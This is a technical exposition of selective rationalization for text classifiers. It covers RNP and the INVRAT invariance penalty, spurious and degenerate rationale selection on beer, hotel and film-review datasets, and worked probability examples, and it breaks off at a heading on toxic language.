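# Invariance and distribution-matching regularizers for selective rationalization

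## How a selective rationale model works and how its selections go wrong

Selective rationalization builds text classifiers that show the words behind each prediction. One part of the model picks a small piece of the input, the rationale, and another part predicts the label from that piece alone. If a beer review gives five stars for looks, a good rationale would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and anyone checking the prediction could read six words instead of the whole review. In post-hoc explanation, by contrast, a separate procedure explains the output of a finished classifier, and its explanation may not match what the classifier did.

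*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the basic model, which later papers call RNP. Its training data contain texts and labels but no annotated rationales, so the model learns which words to select only because it is trained to predict the label well from few of them. This makes the method usable on ordinary datasets, but it also lets the model select words that merely co-occur with the label, or meaningless tokens that the selector uses to signal the label to the predictor. Much of the later research adds training terms to counter these faults.

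### The selector, the predictor and their losses

Let X = (x₁, …, x_l) be a text of l tokens (words and punctuation marks), each represented by a vector, and let Y be its label. RNP consists of two neural networks. The selector, which many papers call the generator or explainer, takes in the whole text and gives every token a probability of selection. Sampling from those probabilities yields a binary mask M = (m₁, …, m_l), with 1 for a token to keep and 0 for a token to drop. The rationale is the element-by-element product of mask and text:

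Z = M ⊙ X = (m₁x₁, …, m_l x_l)

The predictor receives only Z and outputs a probability for each label. Dropped tokens become zeros but keep their places, so the predictor still has access to the positions of the remaining words.

Training adjusts both networks to lower one shared loss:

minimize, over selector and predictor: average of [ H_c(Y, Ŷ) + Ω(M) ]

Here Ŷ is the predictor's output, and the cross-entropy H_c is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. Lei and colleagues used squared error, because beer ratings are numbers; most later work turns the ratings into positive and negative classes and uses cross-entropy. The other part, Ω, keeps the rationale short and readable. Its usual form today is

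Ω(M) = λ₁ · | (m₁ + … + m_l)/l − s | + λ₂ · Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The λ₁ term pushes the share of tokens selected (the sparsity) towards a preset level s, such as 10%. The λ₂ term penalizes switches between kept and dropped tokens, which favours phrases over scattered words. The original version penalized every selected word and had no target level.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative, so Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator. They sampled a few masks for each text and weighted the gradient of each mask's log-probability by that mask's loss. Later models mostly use a differentiable substitute: a rectified continuous distribution, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, or the straight-through trick. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) credits the rectified distribution to Bastings and colleagues. The straight-through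 trick applies a hard mask in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a soft mask in the backward pass.

This simple scheme does well under favourable conditions. On beer reviews chosen for weak correlations between ratings, 96% of the words the 2016 model selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based network and 38% for a linear classifier.

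### The criterion behind the loss

The usual justification for RNP is the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI criterion: among all rationales within the length limit, choose the one that tells most about the label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it as a constrained maximization:

maximize I(Y; Z), subject to Z = M ⊙ X, with M sparse and continuous

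The mutual information between the label Y and the rationale Z is I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z). H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before reading the text, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

Low cross-entropy stands in for high mutual information for the following reason. H(Y) is a property of the data that no selector can change, so maximizing I(Y; Z) amounts to minimizing H(Y | Z). Now let P be the true distribution of the label given the rationale and Q the predictor's estimate of it. Then

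H_c(P, Q) = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and vanishes only when Q equals P. The lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach on a given kind of rationale is therefore exactly H(Y | Z), and driving the loss down over both networks approximates the MMI criterion.

The approximation depends on the quality of the predictor, though. Midway through training, the divergence is not zero, and it is smaller for the kind of text the predictor has been trained on most. If the selector starts out favouring one kind of phrase, the predictor therefore learns mainly from that kind, which makes other phrases look worse than they are. Such local optima are a well-known problem with RNP. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) argues that rationales can also be incomplete, because once a rationale contains one informative phrase, adding another lowers the remaining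 uncertainty only slightly, so training rewards the selector little for finding it.

### Spurious selection: text that goes along with the label

Mutual information measures association, and a review contains plenty of text that is associated with a rating but isn't the reason for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a worked example in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. The task is to predict the label for a beer's smell from a review with one passage on smell and one on taste, each favourable or unfavourable. The brand's reputation is a confounder, a variable that influences two others (here, the two passages) and so makes them correlate. Half of the beers come from a reputable brand. Each passage agrees with the brand's reputation with probability 0.9, and the label agrees with the smell passage with probability 0.9.

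The taste passage has no influence on the smell label in this model, yet it predicts it. If the taste passage is favourable, the brand is reputable with probability 0.9, and so the smell passage is favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The smell label is then positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. Converting these probabilities into the quantities of the MMI criterion gives:

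| Text selected | Probability of a correct guess | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passage | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Taste passage | 0.756 | 0.56 nats | 0.14 nats |
| Smell passage | 0.9 | 0.33 nats | 0.37 nats |

The smell passage carries more than twice as much information about the label as the taste passage, so a search that reached the global optimum would select it. Gradient descent may not reach that optimum, and the criterion is partly responsible. A selector that begins on uninformative words can lower its loss by moving towards either passage. If it reaches the taste passage first, it may get stuck there, because switching to the smell passage may require passing through mixed selections that predict worse. If taste were not correlated with the smell label, only moves towards the smell passage would lower the loss.

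Causal text does not always predict the label better than other text. The gap in the table follows from the probabilities that Liu, Wang and colleagues chose. Chang and colleagues construct a three-variable case in which the cause and two non-causal variables predict the label equally well, so even a perfect optimizer has no reason to prefer the cause. In the beer example, the passages can still be told apart because taste adds no information about the label once smell is known. Liu, Wang and colleagues base their own criterion on this property.

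Trained models do make this mistake. In one positive aroma review that Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce, RNP selected only text about palate, the feel of the beer in the mouth. In a controlled test, Chang and colleagues put a comma or a full stop in front of the text of film reviews and tied the choice of mark to the label in 70% to 90% of the training cases. RNP included the planted mark in its rationale for 78.24% of the test reviews. Its accuracy was 78.9% on validation data where the marks carried no information, and 72.25% on test data where the association was mostly reversed. The planted correlation was far cruder than any in natural text, so although the test demonstrates the mechanism clearly, it is weak evidence of how often the mechanism operates in practice.

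### Degenerate selection: the mask as a code

The hyphen example, also from Liu, Wang and colleagues, shows a different failure. Suppose the selector works out the class of each review from the full text, then selects a "-" in every negative review and never selects one in a positive review. The predictor only needs to check whether its input contains a hyphen, and it will be right whenever the selector was. This works even if hyphens are equally common in positive and negative reviews, because the selector's choice to include a hyphen signals the class. The rationale no longer shows how the review was classified, since the selector did that from the full text.

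Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, the model selects the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. This rationale is one word long and perfectly predictive, so it meets all of RNP's requirements. It fails a further condition, comprehensiveness, which requires the words left out to be clearly less informative than the words selected, because the unselected text still contains everything of substance.

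They also found a milder natural case. When they trained RNP on passages about appearance alone, with tight limits on selection length, it tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown/black color". Most such passages open by describing the colour, so the selector can use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model reached 76.4% accuracy on held-out data, against 82.3% for a predictor given the full passages. Because colour is relevant to appearance, they call the pattern a clue of degeneration rather than proof.

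*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a token unrelated to the label can come to predict it, even when the dataset contains no spurious correlation. Pairs of rationale and label are drawn from P(Y, Z | g), where g is the current selector, but the derivation of the MMI criterion treats them as draws from P(Y, Z). Two variables that are independent in the data can become dependent because of how they are sampled. If g happens to pick full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns that regularity, the gradient then pushes the selector to strengthen it, and the chance imbalance grows until the selection of full stops encodes the label.

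In support, they trained a selector on the sparsity and continuity penalties alone, so that it chose about 10% of each text at random, and then trained a predictor on the fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on whole reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little sentiment, though it may have done badly partly because it was never trained on fragments. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to validation data, a pattern that plain memorization would also produce. The experiment shows convincingly that high training accuracy is no evidence of meaningful rationales, but it is weaker evidence on whether selectors develop codes by themselves.

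Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the damage more directly by deliberately planting a code in the selector, using palate reviews. They first trained the selector to pick the opening token for one class and skip it for the other, then let RNP train as usual. After pre-training to about 67% accuracy on this signal, RNP ended with 83.9% label accuracy and an overlap score of 42.7 with human-marked words. After pre-training to about 76%, label accuracy rose to 87.6% while the overlap score fell to 8.8. So RNP does not recover from a code once the selector has learned it, and the problem can't be detected from label accuracy.

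The same token can be a spurious selection or a degenerate one. Selecting a full stop is spurious if an experimenter has made full stops correlate with the label in the data, and degenerate if the full stop predicts the label only because of when the selector picks it. The distinction matters in practice because changes to the data can remove the spurious correlation without stopping the selector from using full stops to signal the label.

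### What a regularizer adds, and why faithfulness is not enough

The penalties in Ω offer no protection here, because they count tokens and switches without regard to content. A lone hyphen is as short and continuous as a rationale can be. Most remedies therefore add a term that does depend on content, or on how the prediction behaves. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, write the general form as

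L(Z) = L_MMI(Z) + λ · L_penalty(Z)

where L_MMI is the prediction loss and L_penalty is meant to be high for spurious text and low for the true cause. The weight λ is awkward to set. On prediction loss, causal text does best, spurious text comes close behind, and noise does worst. On the penalty, spurious text does worst, and noise may do as well as causal text. With λ too small, moving from noise to spurious text still lowers the total loss, and the selector can get stuck there as before. With λ too large, the penalty drowns out the only term that separates causal text from noise. This reasoning is qualitative, and it comes from authors who propose to replace the MMI criterion altogether, so it does not prove that no good λ exists. It does explain why a penalty that identifies spurious text correctly can still fail in training.

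In RNP, the predictor receives only Z, so unselected words cannot contribute to what it computes. The RNP literature calls this guarantee certification of exclusion. In that sense every rationale is faithful, even the hyphen, because the predictor did base its output on the hyphen. But being faithful to the predictor does not make the selected text a reason for the label in the world. In the smell example, a predictor that relies on taste has a faithful but mistaken rationale. The guarantee is weaker still when the selection is degenerate, because unselected words determine the mask, which determines the prediction, so the words that mattered affect the output without appearing in the rationale.

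### The datasets and rationale F1

Two collections of reviews serve as the standard tests. One, BeerAdvocate, holds about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell (usually called aroma), palate, taste and overall impression. The ratings are correlated, and Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between aspects and 79.1% between taste and the overall score. Correlated BeerAdvocate, which is the data in its original form, is used to test for spurious selection.

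Decorrelated BeerAdvocate is a set of filtered subsets, one per aspect. Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four by linear regression and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%, so most papers report only appearance, aroma and palate. The filter weakens the correlations between ratings but doesn't remove them. Researchers use these subsets mainly to study degenerate selection.

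When about a fifth of the text is selected, plain RNP's published rationale F1 for appearance is much lower on the correlated data (42.0) than on the decorrelated data (72.3). These figures come from different papers, so only the rough size of the gap is reliable.

HotelReview contains TripAdvisor reviews labelled for location, service and cleanliness, and these aspects are less correlated. In both collections, only the test sets have human marks, as *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) notes for the hotel data. The statistics below are from Liu, Wang and colleagues.

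| Aspect | Marked reviews, positive | Marked reviews, negative | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 923 | 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 848 | 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer, palate | 785 | 20 | 12.4% |
| Hotel, location | 104 | 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel, service | 101 | 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99 | 101 | 8.9% |

The usual score is rationale F1, which compares the tokens the model selected with the tokens people marked. It is the harmonic mean of precision P, the share of selected tokens that are marked, and recall R, the share of marked tokens that are selected. This equals 2PR/(P + R), which papers usually multiply by 100. F1 depends on sparsity, so comparisons between methods make sense only at similar sparsity. If people marked 18.5% of the text and the model may select only 10%, recall cannot exceed 54%, and even a model that selects only marked tokens cannot score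 above about 70.

Human annotations are a less exact standard than the decimal places in reported scores suggest. In the beer reviews, annotators marked which aspect each sentence discusses, not which words justify the rating, so a selector gets full precision for any word in a sentence about appearance, even an uninformative one. Yu, Chang and colleagues consider the task relatively easy because an aspect often occupies a single sentence with a clear verdict, and a selector can find that sentence by topic alone. About 97% to 99% of the annotated beer reviews are also positive, so rationale F1 barely measures the quality of selections in negative reviews, where the hyphens appeared.

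Overlap with human marks is also an imperfect measure of causality. Liu, Wang and colleagues defend it because annotators assign the label by looking at the causal text. That holds for datasets in which someone reads a text and then labels it. In BeerAdvocate, however, the reviewer also gave the ratings, so the text and the ratings both come from the reviewer's experience of the beer. The passage on smell is closely related to the smell rating but isn't strictly its cause. The marks are still a sensible guide to what a reader would accept as a reason, but they can't help during training because only the test sets have them. Developers therefore commonly tune their models and decide when to stop training by predictive accuracy, the one measure on which a degenerate selection does well.

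## Requiring the rationale to predict equally well in every environment

Without annotated rationales to train on, a method needs another way to separate the reasons for a label from text that merely accompanies it, and one candidate is the stability of correlations. The correlation between taste passages and the smell rating depends on which beers are in the collection, but the relationship between smell passages and the smell rating should hardly depend on that. If the training data come from several environments with different mixes of beers, a correlation that changes between them is suspect.

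Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a general training method for classifiers. In their example, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, so the link between cows and grass is strong but varies by country, while a cow has the same shape in both. The method aims to learn a representation of the input, Φ(X), on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. With cross-entropy loss, the probability of the label given Φ(X) must therefore be the same in every environment. The practical version adds to each environment's loss R_e a penalty of λ times the squared gradient of R_e with respect to a multiplier on the classifier's output. The gradient is zero when no rescaling of the output would lower that environment's loss. In their main test, the colours of digit images predicted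 the label better than the digits' shapes did during training, but the link between colour and label was reversed at test time. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy and invariant risk minimization reached 66.9%, where shape alone allowed at most 75%. Later findings are mixed. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found clear gains on texts with planted shortcuts, while Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that efficient training can fail even when the data are sufficient to identify the stable features.

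### The invariance constraint

Chang and colleagues apply the same requirement to the selected text instead of a hidden representation. Their method, INVRAT (short for invariant rationalization), adds one condition to the MMI criterion:

maximize I(Y; Z), subject to Z = M ⊙ X, with M sparse and continuous, and Y ⊥ E | Z

E is the environment an example comes from, and ⊥ means independence. The new condition requires that the environment add no information about the label once the rationale is known. For example, if the smell passage of a review is a proper rationale, someone who has guessed the smell rating from it should not change the guess after learning which environment the review came from.

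The argument for the condition assumes that the environment may change how often each kind of text occurs and how different parts of a text occur together, but not how the label depends on the cause. Under this assumption, the cause always satisfies the condition, and other text usually violates it.

### A worked example with three variables

The example that Chang and colleagues use to show this is the one in which the MMI criterion has no reason to prefer the cause. It divides a beer review into three binary variables, where 1 means favourable. X₁ is the smell passage, which causes the smell label Y. X₂ is the overall verdict, which the label influences. X₃ is the palate passage, which has no direct connection with the label but depends on both X₁ and X₂. The probabilities are as follows:

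- X₁ is 1 with probability 0.5, and Y agrees with X₁ with probability 0.9.
- X₂ agrees with Y with probability 0.9.
- X₃ has the same value as X₁ and X₂ when those two agree, and is a coin toss when they differ.

Each variable then predicts the label correctly with probability 0.9. For X₁ this is true by construction, and for X₂ it follows from Bayes' rule because both labels are equally common. When the label is positive, X₁ and X₂ are both 1 with probability 0.81, and exactly one of them is 1 with probability 0.18, so X₃ is 1 with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

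Now add a second environment that differs in one respect only: X₁ is 1 with probability 0.6. A positive label now has probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.522 / 0.564 ≈ 0.926

The same calculation for a negative verdict gives 0.378 / 0.436 ≈ 0.867. The complete results are:

| Variable | First environment, either value | Second environment, value 1 | Second environment, value 0 |
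|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (smell passage) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X₂ (overall verdict) | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| X₃ (palate passage) | 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

Each figure is the probability that the label matches the variable. The figures for X₁ stay the same because the label follows from X₁ by a fixed rule. The figures for X₂ change because X₂ is an effect of the label, and inferring a cause from its effect depends on how common positive labels are, which differs in the new environment. The figures for X₃ change for a similar reason.

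The constraint therefore rules out X₂ and X₃ as rationales on their own, but in this example it doesn't rule them out when combined with X₁. The probability of the label given both X₁ and X₂ depends on how Y follows from X₁ and how X₂ follows from Y. Neither differs between environments, so the pair satisfies Y ⊥ E | Z. The pair also predicts the label better than X₁ alone, leaving an uncertainty of 0.18 nats in the first environment, compared with 0.33 for X₁. If the length limit allows both passages, the criterion selects both. To exclude the pair, the environments must differ in how the overall verdict depends on the label. Chang and colleagues allow for such differences in their general model and build them into their experiment on film reviews.

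### Three networks and a gap penalty

A condition about independence is hard to impose on a neural network directly, so INVRAT restates it in terms of entropy:

Y ⊥ E | Z if and only if H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Knowing the environment as well as the rationale can't raise the average uncertainty about the label, so H(Y | Z, E) is never larger than H(Y | Z). The difference is the information that the environment adds about the label beyond what the rationale gives. H(Y | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor given only Z can reach, and H(Y | Z, E) is the lowest for a predictor given both Z and E, which suggests measuring the difference with two such predictors.

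INVRAT accordingly trains three networks, which its inventors describe as the players of a game. The selector g chooses the rationale as in RNP. The environment-agnostic predictor f_i(Z) predicts the label from the rationale and corresponds to RNP's predictor. The environment-aware predictor f_e(Z, E) has the same task but also receives the identity of the environment. Let L_i* and L_e* be the lowest losses that the two predictors can reach on the current rationales. The selector's objective is

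minimize over g: L_i* + λ · h(L_i* − L_e*)

The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second, the gap penalty, is large when the environment-aware predictor does better than its counterpart, which can only happen if the label's relation to the rationale varies between environments. The function h is convex and increasing for positive gaps, and Chang and colleagues suggest either h(t) = t or the rectifier h(t) = max(0, t). The choice matters when the environment-aware predictor is poorly trained and has the higher loss. With h(t) = t, the selector can then lower its objective by making that predictor even worse, which does not make the rationale more invariant. The rectifier removes this incentive because it is zero whenever the gap is negative.

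The three objectives combine into one minimax problem:

min over g and f_i, max over f_e: L_i(g, f_i) + λ · h(L_i(g, f_i) − L_e(g, f_e))

The expression depends on f_e only through L_e, which enters with a minus sign, so maximizing over f_e trains f_e to predict as well as it can. The selector cooperates with the environment-agnostic predictor and competes with the environment-aware one. The patent on the method, *Game-theoretic invariant rationalization of machine-learning results*, describes the training loop. The selector masks texts from each environment, both predictors classify the masked texts, and each predictor updates its weights to reduce its own loss. The selector then compares the two losses and favours rationales for which they are close. After training, the environment-aware predictor is no longer used, so new texts don't need an environment label.

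In the three-variable example, when equal amounts of data from the two environments are pooled, the cause X₁ has a prediction loss of 0.3251 nats and no gap. X₂ has a slightly lower loss of 0.3239 nats, but a gap of 0.0012 nats. The selector's objective therefore favours X₁ over X₂ only if the penalty weight λ exceeds about 1, and the same threshold applies to X₃. Even then, the choice depends on differences of about a thousandth of a nat, which ordinary training error in two neural networks could easily obscure. A shift in prior from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to separate the variables in theory, but a usable training signal requires environments that differ more.

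The penalty also does not discourage selecting meaningless text. If positive and negative labels are equally common in every environment, random words carry no information about the label in any of them, so the gap is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a predictor with no inputs. Only the prediction loss steers the selector away from such text, so the difficulty of setting λ that Liu, Deng and colleagues describe for penalties in general also applies to INVRAT.

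### The minimax theorem

Besides the argument from causes, Chang and colleagues offer one from prediction on new data. Suppose an adversary designs the test environment after the rationale has been chosen. The adversary may pick any distribution π₁ for X₁, any distribution π₂ for X₂ given X₁ and Y, and any distribution π₃ for X₃ given X₁ and X₂. The only thing out of reach is the link from X₁ to Y. Their theorem states that Z = X₁ solves

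min over Z, max over π₁, π₂, π₃: L_test*(Z; π₁, π₂, π₃)

where Z ranges over all subsets of {X₁, X₂, X₃}, and L_test* is the cross-entropy, in the test environment, of a predictor that learned from the training data. The theorem assumes the causal structure of the example. It also assumes sufficient training data, a predictor that doesn't receive the environment, enough capacity in that predictor to represent the true probabilities, and training that reaches the global optimum.

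In the proof, the adversary turns X₂ and X₃ into pure noise. X₁ then holds all the remaining information about the label, so no rationale can predict it better than X₁ does. A predictor based on X₁ reaches this limit because the rule it learned in training still holds. A predictor based on anything else does no better, and often much worse. In the example, a predictor that learned to predict the label from X₂ with 90% confidence has a loss of about 1.20 nats once X₂ is noise. A predictor that always outputs 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the one based on X₁ stays at 0.33.

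This makes X₁ a sensible target, but doesn't show that INVRAT's training finds it. The proof doesn't use the gap penalty or any difference between the training environments. The guarantee also concerns only the worst case, so if the test environment resembles the training data, a rationale that includes the overall verdict may well predict better than the smell passage alone. Finally, the theorem compares fixed sets of variables, the same for every review, whereas a real selector picks different tokens in each text, which makes degenerate selection possible.

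### Planted punctuation in film reviews

The first experiment Chang and colleagues report is the test with commas and full stops in which RNP relied on a planted shortcut. They randomly split the 25,000 training reviews in the IMDB film-review dataset into two environments. The planted mark matched the label (a comma for positive reviews, a full stop for negative ones) in 90% of reviews in one environment and 70% in the other. The mark plays the role of X₂, an effect of the label, and its dependence on the label differs between the environments.

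Half of the original test reviews became the validation set with the uninformative marks, and the other half the final test set. There the rates were 10% and 30%, so a reader who went by the mark alone would be right about 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. The published version of the paper adds a predictor that received the whole text:

| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the mark in the rationale |
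|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Full-text predictor | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% |
| INVRAT | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |

INVRAT never selected the planted mark, and its accuracy stayed high when the association reversed. It also beat the full-text predictor by nine percentage points on the test set, although it used less text. The full text includes the mark, and a predictor that learned to use it in training loses accuracy when the association reverses. RNP's 72.25% is far above the 20% that the mark alone would give, so its predictor must have relied mostly on other words in the rationale.

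The result shows that the gap penalty can remove a shortcut under very favourable conditions. The environments differed in exactly the correlation that needed removing. When the rationale is the mark alone, knowing the environment improves prediction by 0.032 nats, nearly thirty times as much as for X₂ in the three-variable example. The shortcut was also a single token in a fixed place. Chang and colleagues chose λ, the function h, the weights of the sparsity and continuity penalties, the number of consecutive steps for each network and the length of training by accuracy on the validation set. Because the marks were useless there, this procedure favours settings that ignore them, and someone with an unknown shortcut in the data would have no such validation set. Tuning can't explain the whole difference, since RNP's settings were chosen on the same validation set and it still selected the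 mark in most reviews, but INVRAT has more settings that the validation data can improve.

### Correlated beer reviews

Beer reviews provide a harder test, because the misleading text is natural and fills whole sentences. For each aspect, Chang and colleagues sorted the reviews by the error of a linear regression like the one used to create the decorrelated subsets, but without the overall score. The first training environment came from the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors, where the ratings are most correlated, and the second came from the next quarter. Each environment contained 5,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. The 2,000 validation reviews came from the half of the data with the largest errors, so here too the researchers tuned the models on data with weaker correlations than the training data. They mention the brand of beer as another possible environment but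 don't use it in the experiment.

The selector had to choose one unbroken stretch of 10, 20 or 30 words, starting at the position it scored highest. The baselines did much worse with the softer penalties on sparsity and continuity. Chang and colleagues also trained from several random starting points, because single runs could get stuck in poor local optima.

They compared INVRAT with RNP and with the three-player model from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which was designed to prevent degenerate selection. The three-player model adds a complement predictor, a network that predicts the label from the words left out, and trains the selector to make that prediction fail. The table gives rationale F1 on about 1,000 reviews with human annotations.

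| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | Three-player model | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
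| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT has the highest score in eight of the nine rows and is practically level in the ninth. It leads the better baseline by 20 to 39 points on appearance, but by at most 7 on aroma. At 10 words, the short selections limit all the scores. Judging from the precision and recall figures, the marked passage on appearance averages about 24 words, so a perfect choice of 10 words would score only about 59.

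On appearance, RNP did worse than random selection. At 10 and 20 words, only about 13.5% of the words it selected were in the marked passages, which make up roughly 18.5% of the text, so it must have settled systematically on something else. Validation accuracy did not reveal this problem. With 20 words, it was 77.70% for RNP, 82.56% for the three-player model and 81.30% for INVRAT, yet the three-player model had an F1 of 14.47 and INVRAT had 53.48. Perhaps the validation reviews still contained enough correlation between aspects for the wrong passages to predict well, or perhaps the selectors were signalling the class to their predictors. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

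The palate scores are a reason for caution about INVRAT's reliability. Its recall on palate was 52.75% with a 20-word allowance but only 46.91% with 30 words. A longer passage could have contained the shorter one and had at least the same recall, so the two models must have selected different passages in many reviews. This looks like the sensitivity to starting points that the researchers mention. The results table doesn't include the spread across runs, so small differences between scores mean little.

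Chang and colleagues also had people evaluate the rationales, using 400 reviews per aspect set aside from the less correlated half. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words of a review and guessed which aspect the model had been trained on. Their guesses were most accurate with INVRAT's rationales in every comparison, at all three rationale lengths. The test can reveal spurious selection because a model trained on smell that selects text about palate will mislead the participant. It shows that the selected text is on the right topic, but not that the text justifies the rating.

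### Why invariance does not exclude codes

The case for INVRAT is aimed at spurious selection, and it doesn't carry over to degenerate selection. The three-variable example is enough to demonstrate this, once the selector may choose different tokens in different reviews. Suppose that every review contains at least one comma and one full stop, and that neither has any connection with the beer. The selector has access to the full text, including the smell passage. It selects a comma if X₁ = 1 and a full stop if X₁ = 0. Call the selected mark C. Since C and X₁ determine each other,

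P(Y = 1 | C = comma, E) = P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1, E) = 0.9

in both environments, however common favourable smell passages are. It follows that

H(Y | C, E) = H(Y | C) = H(Y | X₁) ≈ 0.33 nats

The selected mark satisfies the invariance constraint exactly, and the gap penalty is zero. The mark is also as informative about the label as the smell passage, so the prediction loss doesn't favour the passage. Limits on length don't favour it either. A rationale made up only of punctuation can therefore be a global optimum of INVRAT's objective.

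The constraint does restrict what a code may signal. If the selector used commas and full stops to signal the overall verdict X₂, the label would match the code as often as it matches X₂ itself, with probability 0.9 in the first environment and probabilities 0.926 and 0.867 in the second. The gap penalty would then apply. Because a code is as stable as the text it stands for, invariance can force the selector to base its signal on the smell passage, but it doesn't force the selector to show that passage to the reader.

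Real passages are more varied than a binary variable, and this gives the constraint some force against very crude codes. Suppose that a mildly favourable smell passage leads to a positive label 70% of the time and an enthusiastic one 95% of the time, and that a comma stands for both. In an environment where the two kinds are equally common, a comma means a positive label with probability 0.825. If four in five of these passages are enthusiastic, the probability is 0.9. The environment-aware predictor can use the difference, so the code incurs a penalty. But the selector can escape the penalty by using a different token for each kind of passage. More generally, let s be the probability of a positive label given the smell passage, P(Y = 1 | X₁). If the code conveys s, then

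P(Y = 1 | s, E) = s

in every environment, because all the passages behind a given value of s have the same probability of a positive label, whatever their mix. Such a code is invariant and loses no information about the label. A few levels of s would usually be enough, and a review has plenty of tokens and positions with which to express them.

The experiments do little to settle whether INVRAT develops codes in practice. The 0% in the film-review test counts only the planted mark at the start of each review, so it would miss a code made of the reviews' own punctuation. The beer results are better evidence, because if a selector chose arbitrary stretches of text, it would score badly against the human annotations and participants could only guess. But a selector could still signal the class by where it starts its stretch within the right passage and do well on both measures.

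INVRAT also cannot use the complement predictor as a safeguard. In the three-variable example, if the rationale is X₁, then X₂ and X₃ stay among the unselected words, and each still predicts the label with probability 0.9. The complement predictor therefore succeeds, and the selector can make it fail only by also selecting X₂ and X₃, which the invariance constraint is meant to exclude. Chang and colleagues left the three-player model out of the film-review test because its objective would have required it to select every planted mark.

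## Where the environments come from and when invariance fails

INVRAT can only remove a correlation that changes between environments, so what it removes depends largely on how the data is divided. Text collections rarely come with a suitable division, so researchers have had to make their own. A division can leave the misleading correlation the same in every environment, and then the penalty doesn't remove it. It can also change the relationship between the label and its true cause, which makes the method penalize selecting the right text as well.

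### Planted marks and sorted beer reviews

The experiment with punctuation planted in film reviews avoids both problems because Chang and colleagues divided the reviews at random and varied only how often the punctuation mark matched the label. But anyone who can set the strength of a shortcut already knows what it is and could delete it.

Their split of the beer reviews by regression error requires no knowledge of the misleading words, but the error depends on the target rating, so the environment is partly an effect of the label. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *ZIN*, which studies how to form environments from side information. A direct cause or effect of the label still reveals something about the label once the true cause is known, so if it is used to form environments, even the true cause violates the invariance constraint.

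The example with the reputable beer brand illustrates the possible damage. The smell label agrees with the smell passage with probability 0.9, and the taste passage agrees with the smell passage with probability 0.82. In an extreme version of the split, one environment contains the reviews whose smell label agrees with the taste passage, and the other contains the rest. The label agrees with both passages in 0.9 × 0.82 = 73.8% of all reviews and with the taste passage alone in 0.1 × 0.18 = 1.8%. The smell passage therefore predicts the label with probability 0.738 / 0.756 ≈ 0.976 in the first environment, but only 0.162 / 0.244 ≈ 0.664 in the second.

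Knowing the environment improves prediction by 0.08 nats from the smell passage and by 0.56 nats from the taste passage. Under the gap penalty, smell would still score better than taste, but with a penalty weight λ above about 4.4, uninformative words would score better than both. The real split is less extreme because both training environments come from the half of the data with the smallest errors. Dividing the reviews by brand would avoid the problem in this example, because the brand affects the label only through the smell passage.

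### Toxic language: environments from word lists and dialects

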